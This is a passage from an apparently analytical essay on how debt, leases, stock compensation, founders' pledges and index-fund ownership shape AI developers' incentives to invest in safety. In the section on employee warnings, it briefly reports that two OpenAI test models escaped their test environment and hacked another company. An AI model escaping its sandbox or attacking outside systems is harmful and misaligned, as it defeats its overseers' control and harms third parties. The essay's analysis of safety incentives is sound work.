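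xAI's merger with SpaceX changed what lenders look at. On its own, xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on sales of $3.2 billion in 2025, so anyone lending to it had to worry about whether it could repay. SpaceX's lenders can also rely on income from satellite internet and rocket launches. An expert quoted in The Business Times' *‘A lot of leeway’* (2026) called the combined business "both unusually strong and unusually hard to model". In November, SpaceX arranged about $44 billion more to finance Nvidia chips, according to ABC Money's *Apollo, Goldman price $44bn SpaceX financing for GPU buildout* (2026). A separate vehicle issued that debt, and SpaceX cannot cancel the lease whose payments repay it.

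Less is known about OpenAI, which is still private. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion, based on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. BitDegree's *Sam Altman Rejects Idea of Government Bailout for OpenAI* reports that in November 2025 the company had about $1.4 trillion of computing and data-centre commitments and roughly $20 billion of annual revenue. The commitments total is hard to interpret without knowing how much OpenAI could cancel or postpone.

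### How fixed payments press on safety

A developer with large fixed payments needs its revenue to arrive on schedule. If it holds back a model for three months of extra testing, it must keep making those payments while it waits for the revenue. Anthropic's commitments over the coming year average nearly $18 billion every three months.

Anthropic can afford such a delay with the cash it now holds, but the pressure should grow later. Infobae's figures imply that its computing payments will average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Its revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so revenue has to grow substantially just to cover those payments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic warned that new hardware may arrive before the revenue it supports.

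Under one contract, Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes. The interest rate is 9%, but UA.News reports that it rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, that would cost another $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price. This penalty is modest for a company of Anthropic's size, but it would make a safety delay more expensive if the delay caused Anthropic to fail to meet those conditions.

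In September, Amodei called for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Anthropic's second chip-leasing deal followed in October. A company may want more computing to serve customers with its existing models, so the deal does not show that he was insincere. But each non-cancellable contract makes a long pause harder to afford.

Fixed payments can occasionally make safety work cheaper. If Anthropic must pay for computing that no customer wants, it can run tests on the idle chips at almost no extra cost. But it now has more demand than capacity. It earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, so chips it sets aside for testing could probably be earning money instead.

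Nobody has measured how debt affects safety at AI developers, but other industries offer some evidence. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that less profitable US airlines tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injuries at US companies rose with debt and after cash shortfalls, and fell after companies received extra cash. The Superfund study of parent companies found larger changes where the parent was close to financial distress.

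Evidence that debt makes companies gamble is weaker. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied oil and gas companies, which can drill in proven fields or explore for new ones at greater risk. They explored less as their debts grew heavier. The reduction was largest where loans were short-term and covenants were tight, which suggests that these protections work for lenders.

These findings are compatible if lenders mainly restrain the risks that threaten repayment. A lender loses money when an exploration well fails, but usually not when a worker is injured. An indebted AI developer might therefore become more careful about expensive new ventures while cutting back on tests that mainly benefit outsiders.

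SpaceX's debts are small relative to its value, so they give shareholders little reason to gamble at lenders' expense. Its $25 billion of bonds and $44 billion of chip financing together equal about 4% of the roughly $1.7 trillion it was worth at its late November share price. Anthropic is closer to the point where shareholders would gain from such gambles. If its $680 billion of firm commitments were all debt, they would equal about a quarter of the company's total value, enough to make shareholders favour the wilder gamble above but not the milder one. Treating them as debt overstates the problem, because Anthropic gets computing in return. Shareholders at both companies currently have much more to gain from risks that fall on outsiders than from risks that fall on lenders.

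A high share price also makes lenders less watchful, because shareholders would have to lose more than a trillion dollars before lenders lost anything. That protection can shrink quickly, since much of it rests on hopes for future profits. At CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI computing and has about $50 billion of debt, the yearly cost of insuring $100 of debt against default reached about $13 in November 2026, according to Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, which cites Reuters. When their protection shrinks, lenders can sell their loans instead of watching the borrower more closely. ING and Société Générale have tried to sell $800 million of data-centre loans, according to Omni's *Oro för AI-utbyggnaden*, which cites the Financial Times.

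### Who collects first after a disaster

Lenders guard against default, so they care about a disaster only if it would stop the developer from paying them. Even then, a lender with good collateral may lose nothing. In an American insolvency, it collects first from the sale of that collateral. Whatever remains after the costs of the case and a few special claims goes to unsecured creditors, who have no collateral, in proportion to what they are owed. People the company has injured are normally unsecured creditors, and so are most suppliers claiming damages for breach of contract.

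Suppose a disaster leaves a developer with assets that would sell for $100 billion. It owes $40 billion to secured lenders, $60 billion to unsecured suppliers and $300 billion to injured people. The secured lenders take their $40 billion. The remaining $60 billion has to cover $360 billion in claims, so the suppliers and injured people get about 17 cents on the dollar. The injured people get $50 billion and the suppliers get $10 billion.

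If nobody had collateral, every claimant would recover 25 cents on the dollar. The lenders would get $10 billion, the suppliers $15 billion and the injured people $75 billion. Collateral is therefore worth $30 billion to the lenders in this disaster, and $25 billion of that would otherwise go to the injured people.

Bebchuk and Fried (1996) objected to this transfer in *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy*. A supplier that sees a company pledging its best assets can charge more or demand payment in advance, but future victims can't. The company and its lender can therefore agree on collateral partly at the victims' expense and share the benefit through a lower interest rate. Bebchuk and Fried argued that this encourages companies to pledge too much and gives companies and lenders too little reason to prevent harm.

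They proposed two ways to weaken the lenders' priority. Under an adjustable rule, secured lenders would be paid before creditors who could have changed their terms, but not before those who couldn't. Under a fixed-fraction rule, only part of each secured loan would be paid first, and the rest would rank with the unsecured claims. The table shows the example under both rules, with the fixed fraction set at 75%.

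| Rule | Secured lenders | Suppliers | Injured people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured lenders collect first, as now | $40bn | $10bn | $50bn |
| First 75% of each secured loan collects first | $32bn | $11bn | $57bn |
| Adjustable rule | $25bn | $0 | $75bn |

Under the adjustable rule, the lenders would lose $15 billion in a disaster that now costs them nothing. If they thought such a disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, they would want about 0.4 percentage points more interest, and they could offer a discount to a developer that persuaded them the chance was lower. They would then have a reason to ask about safety tests as well as cash. But they could never lose more than the $40 billion they had lent, so they would still have little reason to care whether a disaster cost $300 billion or $3 trillion.

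The legal scholars Steven Harris and Charles Mooney defended full priority, arguing that a company free to sell its property outright should be equally free to pledge it as collateral. A practical objection is that lenders would charge every developer more, including safe ones, if they could not tell which were dangerous.

Leasing could also defeat the reform. AI XPV Platform owns the chips that Anthropic uses, so under a genuine lease they would not be among Anthropic's assets, and injured people could not claim a share of them no matter how claims were ranked. Courts can treat a lease as a disguised loan, but lenders would have a strong incentive to design leases that courts would accept as genuine.

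Lawmakers and courts have sometimes required secured lenders to give up part of their claim on a failed company's assets. British law reserves part of some collateral for unsecured creditors, though only up to £800,000 per company. In 1996 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed reserving 20% of collateral for them, but American law did not change. Canada's supreme court went further for environmental harm in its 2019 *Redwater* decision, ruling that a bankrupt oil company's estate had to meet its duties to clean up old wells before it paid the company's secured lender.

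### If lenders expect a government rescue

Lenders have even less reason to watch a company if they think a government would repay them. In the gamble above, lenders lose 60 when the company fails. If taxpayers covered that loss, lenders would receive 80 either way and would have no reason to object, so their covenants would no longer protect anyone. On average, shareholders would still gain 20 and taxpayers would lose 30.

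Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, started a dispute in November 2025 when she raised the idea of a government guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). She soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that her use of the word had muddied her point. Dataconomy (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that at least five American companies were building frontier models and that others would replace one that failed. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

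Warren was not reassured, and in a letter to the White House published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she pointed out that OpenAI had asked the government in October for loan guarantees, grants and a wider tax credit. She suspected the company of entangling itself with the economy so deeply that the government would have to step in. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, disagreed, arguing that no technology company is too big to fail and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley.

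Sacks and Albergotti have the better argument if one developer fails because its rivals are winning, but their argument is weaker if several fail together, because the developers share suppliers and lenders. Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals since 2023 in which about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt supported $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. A government that would let OpenAI fail might still rescue the banks or chipmakers that had relied on OpenAI's payments, which would benefit those companies' lenders.

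The US government has offered no general guarantee since then, but it has moved closer to the industry. In June 2026 it was discussing taking shares in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, which warned that owning shares would give the government a financial reason to rescue the company. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, criticised a bill that the Senate had passed that month to speed up construction. The bill does not promise to repay anybody, so "bailout" is an exaggeration. But they also describe how the SEC had effectively exempted some data-centre debt from important rules, which makes it easier for lenders to sell that debt on. This change is more relevant here because lenders who plan to sell a loan soon have little reason to study the borrower.

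Prices suggest that lenders do not yet count on a government rescue. The main part of SpaceX's chip financing yielded about 8.3% in November, 3.45 percentage points more than US government bonds, even though it was backed by collateral and rated investment grade. In October, Musk said lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centres, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX raised $40 billion in debt deal, predicts neocloud shakeout*. Lenders who expected the government to repay them would have been less selective.

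## Employees and business partners who hold shares

Employees and suppliers, like lenders, have reason to want a stable company, because their wages and fees do not grow with its profits. But AI developers have paid many of them partly in stock, which gives them a reason to accept more risk for growth.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic undermined their safeguards by giving large stakes in future profits to staff and technology companies they could not do without. The safeguards limited shareholders' power over the board, because both companies expected shareholders to press for profit. The chapter calls the holders of these large stakes "superstakeholders". Its title refers to an older theory that market pressure erodes a listed company's social aims, and the chapter argues that superstakeholders can do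 the same to a private company.

Employees and business partners who hold shares can put more pressure on a board than most voting shareholders can, because researchers can leave for a rival and a cloud supplier can refuse to provide more capacity. An investor who has bought new shares can't take the money back. Employees and partners keep this leverage even if the company's charter takes votes away from shareholders.

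OpenAI and Anthropic paid in stock because they had little else to offer. AI researchers are scarce, so they can demand high pay, but a start-up without profits has little cash and few willing lenders. The chapter adds that ordinary employees fear losing their jobs if a gamble fails, whereas skilled AI researchers can quickly find new ones.

Anthropic no longer lacks cash. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, it had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, but would have made $2.46 billion without stock pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Those two items cost about $3 billion, which is small compared with the cash it now holds. It could replace much of its stock pay with salary, but stock discourages employees from leaving, because those who leave give up any shares they haven't yet stayed long enough to receive.

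### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and its for-profit subsidiaries. The directors had no duty to increase profits, and no shareholder could vote them out. Generally, only a director or Delaware's attorney general could sue to enforce the directors' duties. The board was therefore legally free to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and did so on November 17, saying it had lost confidence in him.

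Employees could withhold their work. Nearly all of them threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Microsoft made the threat credible by promising them all jobs. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no employees.

Microsoft could withhold money and computing. The Harvard chapter cites a press report that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised that January. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. The chapter cites no threat by Microsoft to withhold either, and Microsoft's job offers may have been enough without one.

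Many employees were also waiting to sell shares. OpenAI had been arranging for investors to buy them, but after the dismissal some investors began pulling out and considered valuing OpenAI's stock at zero. In February 2024, after Altman's return, the investment firm Thrive Capital bought employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. If OpenAI had issued no new shares in between, stock worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth nearly $2.8 million at the later one.

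Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Time attributed his return to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff.

The events are well documented, but it is less clear why the employees acted as they did. The Harvard chapter infers that they wanted to protect their shares, but acknowledges that this is speculation. They may also have been loyal to Altman, angry with a board that had explained very little, or afraid that the company would collapse. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part. Both financial interest and loyalty would have led employees to support Altman's return, so the episode can't show which mattered more.

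It is also unclear whether the dismissal was about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said its aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. A law firm hired by OpenAI to review the events concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety. The episode is strong evidence that staff and a business partner can overrule a board that shareholders do not control, but weak evidence that they would do so to get a dangerous model released.

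### How stock pay changes attitudes to risk

Options give employees a reason to favor risk. In this example, a company's shares are worth $100 each, and a gamble is equally likely to raise that to $150 or cut it to $30. One employee owns a share, another has an option to buy one at $80, and a third has an old option to buy one at $5.

| What the employee holds | No gamble | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Average result of the gamble |
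|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share | $100 | $150 | $30 | $90 |
| Option to buy at $80 | $20 | $70 | $0 | $35 |
| Option to buy at $5 | $95 | $145 | $25 | $85 |

The gamble lowers the average value of a share, but it raises the average value of the $80 option because the option can't fall below zero. The holder of the old option has so much value to lose that they would oppose the gamble, as a shareholder would. At a company that has grown as fast as Anthropic, long-serving staff may therefore have less appetite for risk than recent recruits with options. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, joined in April 2024, and options made up nearly all of the 9.5 million shares that Financial Express listed for him. If most of those options date from his first year, when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value, their value now rises and falls much like that of ordinary shares.

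An employee's unvested shares rise and fall in value with the company, but they mainly reward results that appear before the shares vest. The Harvard chapter points out that conditions on stock that vests in three years would not restrain a researcher whose work might contribute to a disaster decades later. A researcher in demand could also get a new stock grant from the next employer if the company failed.

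Concentrated wealth, however, pushes employees toward caution, as it can founders. Someone with $10 million of company stock and few other savings might well refuse to trade that stock for a coin toss between $25 million and nothing, even though the toss would pay $12.5 million on average. The first few million dollars would change that person's life far more than the rest.

Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger. Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend measured the net effect for American chief executives in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (2017), using pay plans that produced large grants at mostly predetermined times. A 10% increase in new options made the company's share price 2.8% to 4.2% more volatile, mainly because the company borrowed more. This suggests that options encourage financial risk, but it is weak evidence about accidents or about researchers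 who don't run the company.

Even a cautious employee is protecting only the value of their own stock. A developer could make staff care about harm to outsiders too by giving them more shares if the company met safety goals and fewer if accidents happened. The Harvard chapter argues that this probably wouldn't work well. Somebody would have to measure safety, and a board under commercial pressure might set easy goals. Research on similar bonuses for environmental and social goals found that executives nearly always earned them. Waiting decades to see whether a model was safe before awarding the shares would be more accurate, but few people would take a job on those terms.

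### What changes when staff can sell

A lock-up is an agreement not to sell shares for a set period after a company lists. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must use plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling.

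An employee who had $10 million of stock and sold 10% on the first day would still have $9 million at risk. If a public warning about safety cut the share price by a third, the employee would lose $3 million. After the second sale, assuming the share price had not changed, the same fall would cost about $1.8 million. Selling therefore makes it cheaper to speak out or resign, but it also leaves the employee with less to lose from a later disaster.

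Preset plans for selling shares stop an employee who discovers a serious flaw from selling before the news gets out, so the employee has a financial reason to get the flaw fixed. However, an employee whose sale is due next week would still gain if the news came out after the sale. The plans may also help employees monitor the company, because managers can share sensitive information with less worry that staff will trade on it.

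Anthropic's seven founders each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering for roughly $280 million. That was only 1.4% of each founder's stake, and they may sell up to 29% of their locked shares from spring 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. By contrast, no existing shareholder sold in SpaceX's offering, and Musk agreed to keep his shares for 366 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). With $280 million in cash, a founder no longer has to fear personal ruin if Anthropic fails, which removes one reason for caution.

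### Partners that invest, supply and compete

Large technology companies can be an AI developer's shareholders, suppliers and rivals at the same time.

| Partner | What it owns | What it sells to the developer | How it competes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 24% of OpenAI and a much smaller stake in Anthropic | Cloud computing, to both | Its own models and AI assistants |
| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic, or 23.8% if it converts all its notes | Cloud computing and chips | Its own models |
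| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic | Cloud computing and chips | Its Gemini models |
| Nvidia | Shares in Anthropic and OpenAI | Chips, directly or through cloud companies | Very little |

Anthropic's $26 billion private share sale in November 2026 strengthened these ties. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* reports that Google and Nvidia each agreed to invest $10 billion; the chipmaker AMD, $2.5 billion; Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron, $1 billion each; and the chip manufacturer TSMC, $500 million. Part of Google's money fulfilled an earlier commitment, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*. The shares generally carry no votes.

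Partners with small stakes have more to gain as suppliers than as shareholders. If Anthropic buys something it doesn't need, the supplier gains overall whenever its profit margin on the sale is larger than the fraction of Anthropic it owns. At the listing price, Nvidia's $10 billion bought about 0.7% of the company. At a 50% profit margin, Nvidia would earn $5 billion by selling Anthropic $10 billion of unnecessary chips and lose only about $70 million on its shares. Google has a much bigger stake, but at a 30% margin it would still earn $3 billion on sales of the same size and lose about $1.4 billion. Both would have reason to dislike a safety pause that postponed orders, even if the pause was good for Anthropic.

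A shareholder that competes with the developer has different interests. If Google's Gemini took $10 billion of profit from Anthropic, Google would gain $10 billion and lose about $1.4 billion on its Anthropic shares. Google might therefore welcome a delay at Anthropic, but it would have no similar reason to delay Gemini.

Microsoft's position shows how far these interests can diverge. Its stake in OpenAI is worth roughly $300 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation, up from the $135 billion that StartupCafe's *Startup-ul AI Anthropic ajunge să valoreze 350 miliarde dolari* reported in November 2025. That month, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft, Nvidia To Invest Up To $15 Billion In Anthropic* noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had begun to compete more openly. Microsoft can now earn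 money whether its customers choose OpenAI's models, Anthropic's or its own.

Anthropic's partners have less power over it than Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023. A contract caps Google's stake at 15%, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also buys computing from several suppliers, so none of them could bring it to a halt alone, and long contracts bind the suppliers as well as Anthropic. But all of the suppliers earn more when Anthropic buys more computing, so having several does not protect it from pressure to do so.

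Business partners have some reason to monitor safety. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers, who would complain to them if a model leaked data or damaged software. Customers would probably not complain about dangers they could not see.

### Employees who watch for danger

Employees can see test results and shortcuts that shareholders never hear about, and many joined AI developers because they worried about the technology. The scarcity of skilled staff, which gave OpenAI's employees power in 2023, can also favour safety, because a developer that neglects safety can lose valuable people to a competitor. In May 2024, two leaders of OpenAI's safety work resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained as he left that OpenAI was putting eye-catching products ahead of safety, and he joined Anthropic within weeks. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had "a lot more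 to do", Time reported.

Stock can also keep people quiet. OpenAI's exit agreements used to let it cancel stock that former employees had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after press reports about them. Few people would do what Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, did before the change. He resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign the agreement although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

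California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate it. This protection applies only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing serious safety risks, and it does not cover going to the press. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers inside the company.

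The listings of 2026 added another protection, because US law shields employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. It could help someone at Anthropic or SpaceX who revealed that the company had lied to investors about a safety test, but not someone who thought a product was too dangerous if the company had described it accurately.

The largest public warning by employees came in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. As thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

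The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, so this was not staff confronting their managers. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded in support, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Employees risked little by signing, and nobody threatened to resign. The signers were also a minority, since the more than 1,100 who signed came from nearly a dozen companies and Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees.

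The letter still shows that many people with a stake in AI profits want a way to limit the race. According to the letter, each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. A slowdown across all developers would probably reduce the value of a signer's shares less than a slowdown at the signer's company alone, so an employee could support the first and still oppose the second. It is unknown whether staff would threaten to resign to stop an unsafe release, as they did to bring back Altman.

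### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's founders have promised to give 80% of their shares to charity, a gift worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Each founder has about $20 billion of stock and would keep about $4 billion. With the pledge, a 10% rise in the share price would add $400 million to a founder's own wealth instead of $2 billion.

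The pledge makes precautions cheaper for the founders personally. With their combined 10% stake, they would now bear $4 million of the net cost of the $50 million safety test described earlier, but only $800,000 after giving away four-fifths of their shares. They would keep control, because their 50.1% of general votes does not depend on how many shares they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. But they would also lose less if their carelessness damaged the company.

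The pledge does not necessarily weaken the profit motive, because a founder who values money for charity as much as personal wealth has as much reason as before to want a higher share price. Such a founder may be more willing to take risks, since a tenth billion dollars adds little to one person's comfort but could pay for a lot of medicine. But someone who cares that much about strangers should also care about harming them, unlike an investor interested only in returns. The pledge is better evidence of the founders' values than of how they will judge a particular risk.

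Other gifts spread the interest in Anthropic's share price more widely. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme in which the company matches their stock donations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company has also promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which may receive another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. A 50% rise from the baseline could therefore more than double the value of the fund's holding.

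Together with the founders' pledge, these schemes commit roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes. Some of the money may pay for outside research on AI safety, which would help people who hold no claim on the company. But an organisation that expects a large gift of Anthropic stock benefits if the share price stays high, so it may be slower to criticise the company.

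## Whether owners of the whole market would restrain one developer

Founders, employees and business partners often have much of their money in one or two AI developers. A diversified owner, such as an index fund, owns a small share of nearly every listed company, including many that a disaster at an AI developer could damage. It therefore has a financial reason to care about some of the losses that other shareholders ignore.

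### Why a fund might want one company to earn less

Condon (2021) made this argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner*. Suppose BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, forced the oil companies Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and their shares fell by 20% as a result. BlackRock's funds would lose $6.3 billion on those shares. But Condon used a well-known climate model to estimate that the funds would avoid $9.7 billion of damage across their holdings, for a net gain of $3.4 billion.

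Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, reached a similar conclusion from investment theory. Holding many companies protects an investor against trouble at any one of them, but not against dangers to the whole market, so Gordon argued that index funds should use their votes mainly against those dangers. If an activist investor wanted a large bank to take more risk, for example, an index fund might do better to support cautious managers, because a failure like that of Lehman Brothers in 2008 would also hurt the fund's other shares.

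The same could be true of an AI developer. Suppose that delaying a model for more safety tests would cost a developer $50 billion, but would cut by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that takes 20% off the value of the world's listed companies. If those companies are worth $150 trillion, the disaster would cost their owners $30 trillion, so the delay would be worth $300 billion to them on average. The table assumes that the developer is worth $2 trillion.

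| Owner | Share of the delay's cost | Average gain from the lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fund holding 5% of every company | $2.5bn | $15bn |
| Founder holding 10% of the developer and nothing else | $5bn | At most $2bn, if the disaster would make the developer worthless |

The fund would benefit from any delay that cut the chance of disaster by more than about 0.17 percentage points, while the founder would benefit only if the cut were more than 2.5 points. A small saver with $10,000 spread across the whole market has the same interest as the fund, because they would lose about $3 from the delay and gain $20.

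A founder could share this interest, because shares with extra votes let founders sell most of their stock without losing control. If the founder in the example sold the whole $200 billion stake and invested the proceeds across the whole market, the delay would cost him about $67 million and gain him $400 million on average. Dharmapala and Khanna (2023), in *Controlling Externalities*, call this a neglected advantage of such shares, though a founder with little stock also has more reason to enrich himself at the company's expense.

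Founders rarely spread their money across the whole market. Dharmapala and Khanna studied 25 large technology-focused companies and found that controlling shareholders generally had between half and nearly all of their wealth in the company they controlled. Founders may be too optimistic about their own companies or want to postpone capital gains tax, and other investors may prefer them to keep a large stake.

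Diversified shareholders also welcome gambles that threaten only one company, and Gordon points out that they push managers to borrow more. They would therefore want an AI developer to take risks with its own money and to be careful only about disasters that could damage their other holdings.

### Why fund managers may do little

Savers receive an index fund's returns, but the company that manages the fund usually votes the fund's shares and earns only a fee. If that fee were 0.05% of assets a year, the delay would raise the fund's expected value by $12.5 billion and the manager's yearly income by about $6 million. Rival managers with similar holdings would benefit without doing anything. The manager would also find it hard to advertise its success, because nobody would see the disaster it had helped prevent.

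Gordon accepts that index funds' low fees leave little money for dealing with individual companies, and expects the funds mostly to vote on proposals from other investors. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard is more critical, arguing that index funds spend far too little on improving the companies they own, according to the programme of a conference held by Columbia Law School and ECGI (2020). Gilje, Gormley and Levit add that many investors pay little attention to any one company, which gives its managers less incentive to protect those investors' other holdings, and that the growth of index funds can, in some circumstances, reduce that incentive further.

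A large asset manager also runs many funds, and the law requires it to serve the investors in each one. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Tallarita (2023) examined the theory that index fund managers will sacrifice one company's profits to increase the value of a whole portfolio. He simulated an emissions cut that cost oil companies $1 trillion and benefited all other companies by $1.2 trillion. A State Street fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gained $2.6 billion, but State Street's energy fund lost $4.2 billion.

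A safety delay could cause the same conflict. A hypothetical $40 billion technology fund with a quarter of its money in the developer would lose $250 million from the delay and gain at most $160 million on average, so its investors could object if the manager supported the delay to benefit the manager's other funds. Tallarita argues in *Fiduciary Deadlock* that directors and controlling shareholders also face conflicting duties, and that portfolio primacy therefore can't achieve ambitious social goals under existing law.

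In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a Delaware court rejected a Meta shareholder's claim that directors must consider their shareholders' other investments. The court held that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, not as owners of the wider economy, though a company can choose a different rule in its charter. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) agrees that courts can't compel directors to protect diversified shareholders' other holdings, but argues that directors may choose to. An AI developer's board could therefore agree to a costly delay at the request of index funds, but the funds couldn't sue to get one.

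Index funds would also struggle to win a vote. Tallarita found that insiders held more than 5% of the shares at companies making up about two-thirds of the listed oil, gas and coal sector by value. He thought that was enough insider ownership to frustrate index funds. Founders or a trust can outvote index funds at SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic. Index funds have more influence at Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, but Microsoft doesn't appoint OpenAI's directors.

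### What large asset managers have done

Investors' response to climate change provides the best evidence that diversified owners sometimes act. By 2019, 360 investors with $34 trillion of assets had joined Climate Action 100+, a campaign to make large polluters cut their emissions. Tallarita cites research linking larger stakes held by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street to later falls in companies' emissions. He doubts that a wish to protect the value of their portfolios explains this. Fund managers may have wanted to attract environmentally minded savers, or expected governments to restrict emissions anyway.

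That pressure has since weakened. State Street's asset management arm left Climate Action 100+ in 2024, and BlackRock reduced its involvement. In February 2025, the SEC warned that a large investor could lose the right to use a simpler disclosure form if it pressed managers to change policy, for example by making its votes for directors depend on the change. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the guidance. A large investor that asked a developer to delay an AI model and threatened to vote against its directors would risk losing the right to use the simpler form.

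Investors have paid some attention to how boards oversee AI. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, published its expectations for such oversight in 2023. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, said in its 2025 guidelines that it might oppose directors whose poor oversight of AI had caused material harm to shareholders. That policy would not apply to a company that harmed only outsiders. In 2026, the fund overseers who wrote to SpaceX objected to Musk's voting power, which affects safety only indirectly.

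The largest asset managers have, at least publicly, done more to finance AI than to slow it down. In October 2025, a group including BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Index funds also have to buy Anthropic's shares once the company enters the indexes they track, whatever their managers think of its safety record.

### Losses that no portfolio contains

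Even a perfectly diligent index fund would count only losses to companies it owned. The world's listed companies are worth $150 trillion, or about $18,750 for each person alive. An investor who owned all of them and cared only about their value would put the cost of human extinction at that amount per person. US regulators use a figure of roughly $13 million per life, which is almost 700 times higher.

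Some people's losses would matter even less to owners of the whole market. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's population, but Tallarita found that they provided only 8% of the revenue of companies held by BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. An attack that killed many people in those regions might hardly affect the funds. The funds could even gain from a measure that protected large companies at the expense of consumers or small businesses.

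Tallarita also argues that investors give too little weight to the distant future. An investor who owns 1% of the economy and discounts future gains by 2% a year would pay about $809 million in 2023 to prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2150. At 7%, which is closer to the return shareholders expect, the same investor would pay no more than $2 million. This objection is weaker for AI if the danger is near. A dollar lost five years from now counts as about 91 cents today at 2% and 71 cents at 7%, so the choice of rate matters much less.

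### When the same funds own rival developers

An index fund that owns several AI developers gains little when one takes customers from another. In the two-company race described earlier, someone who owned just one developer would want it to skip safety. But the two developers together averaged $100 billion if both took care and $70 billion otherwise. Someone who owned 5% of each would average $5 billion if both took care and $3.5 billion otherwise, so they would want both to take care.

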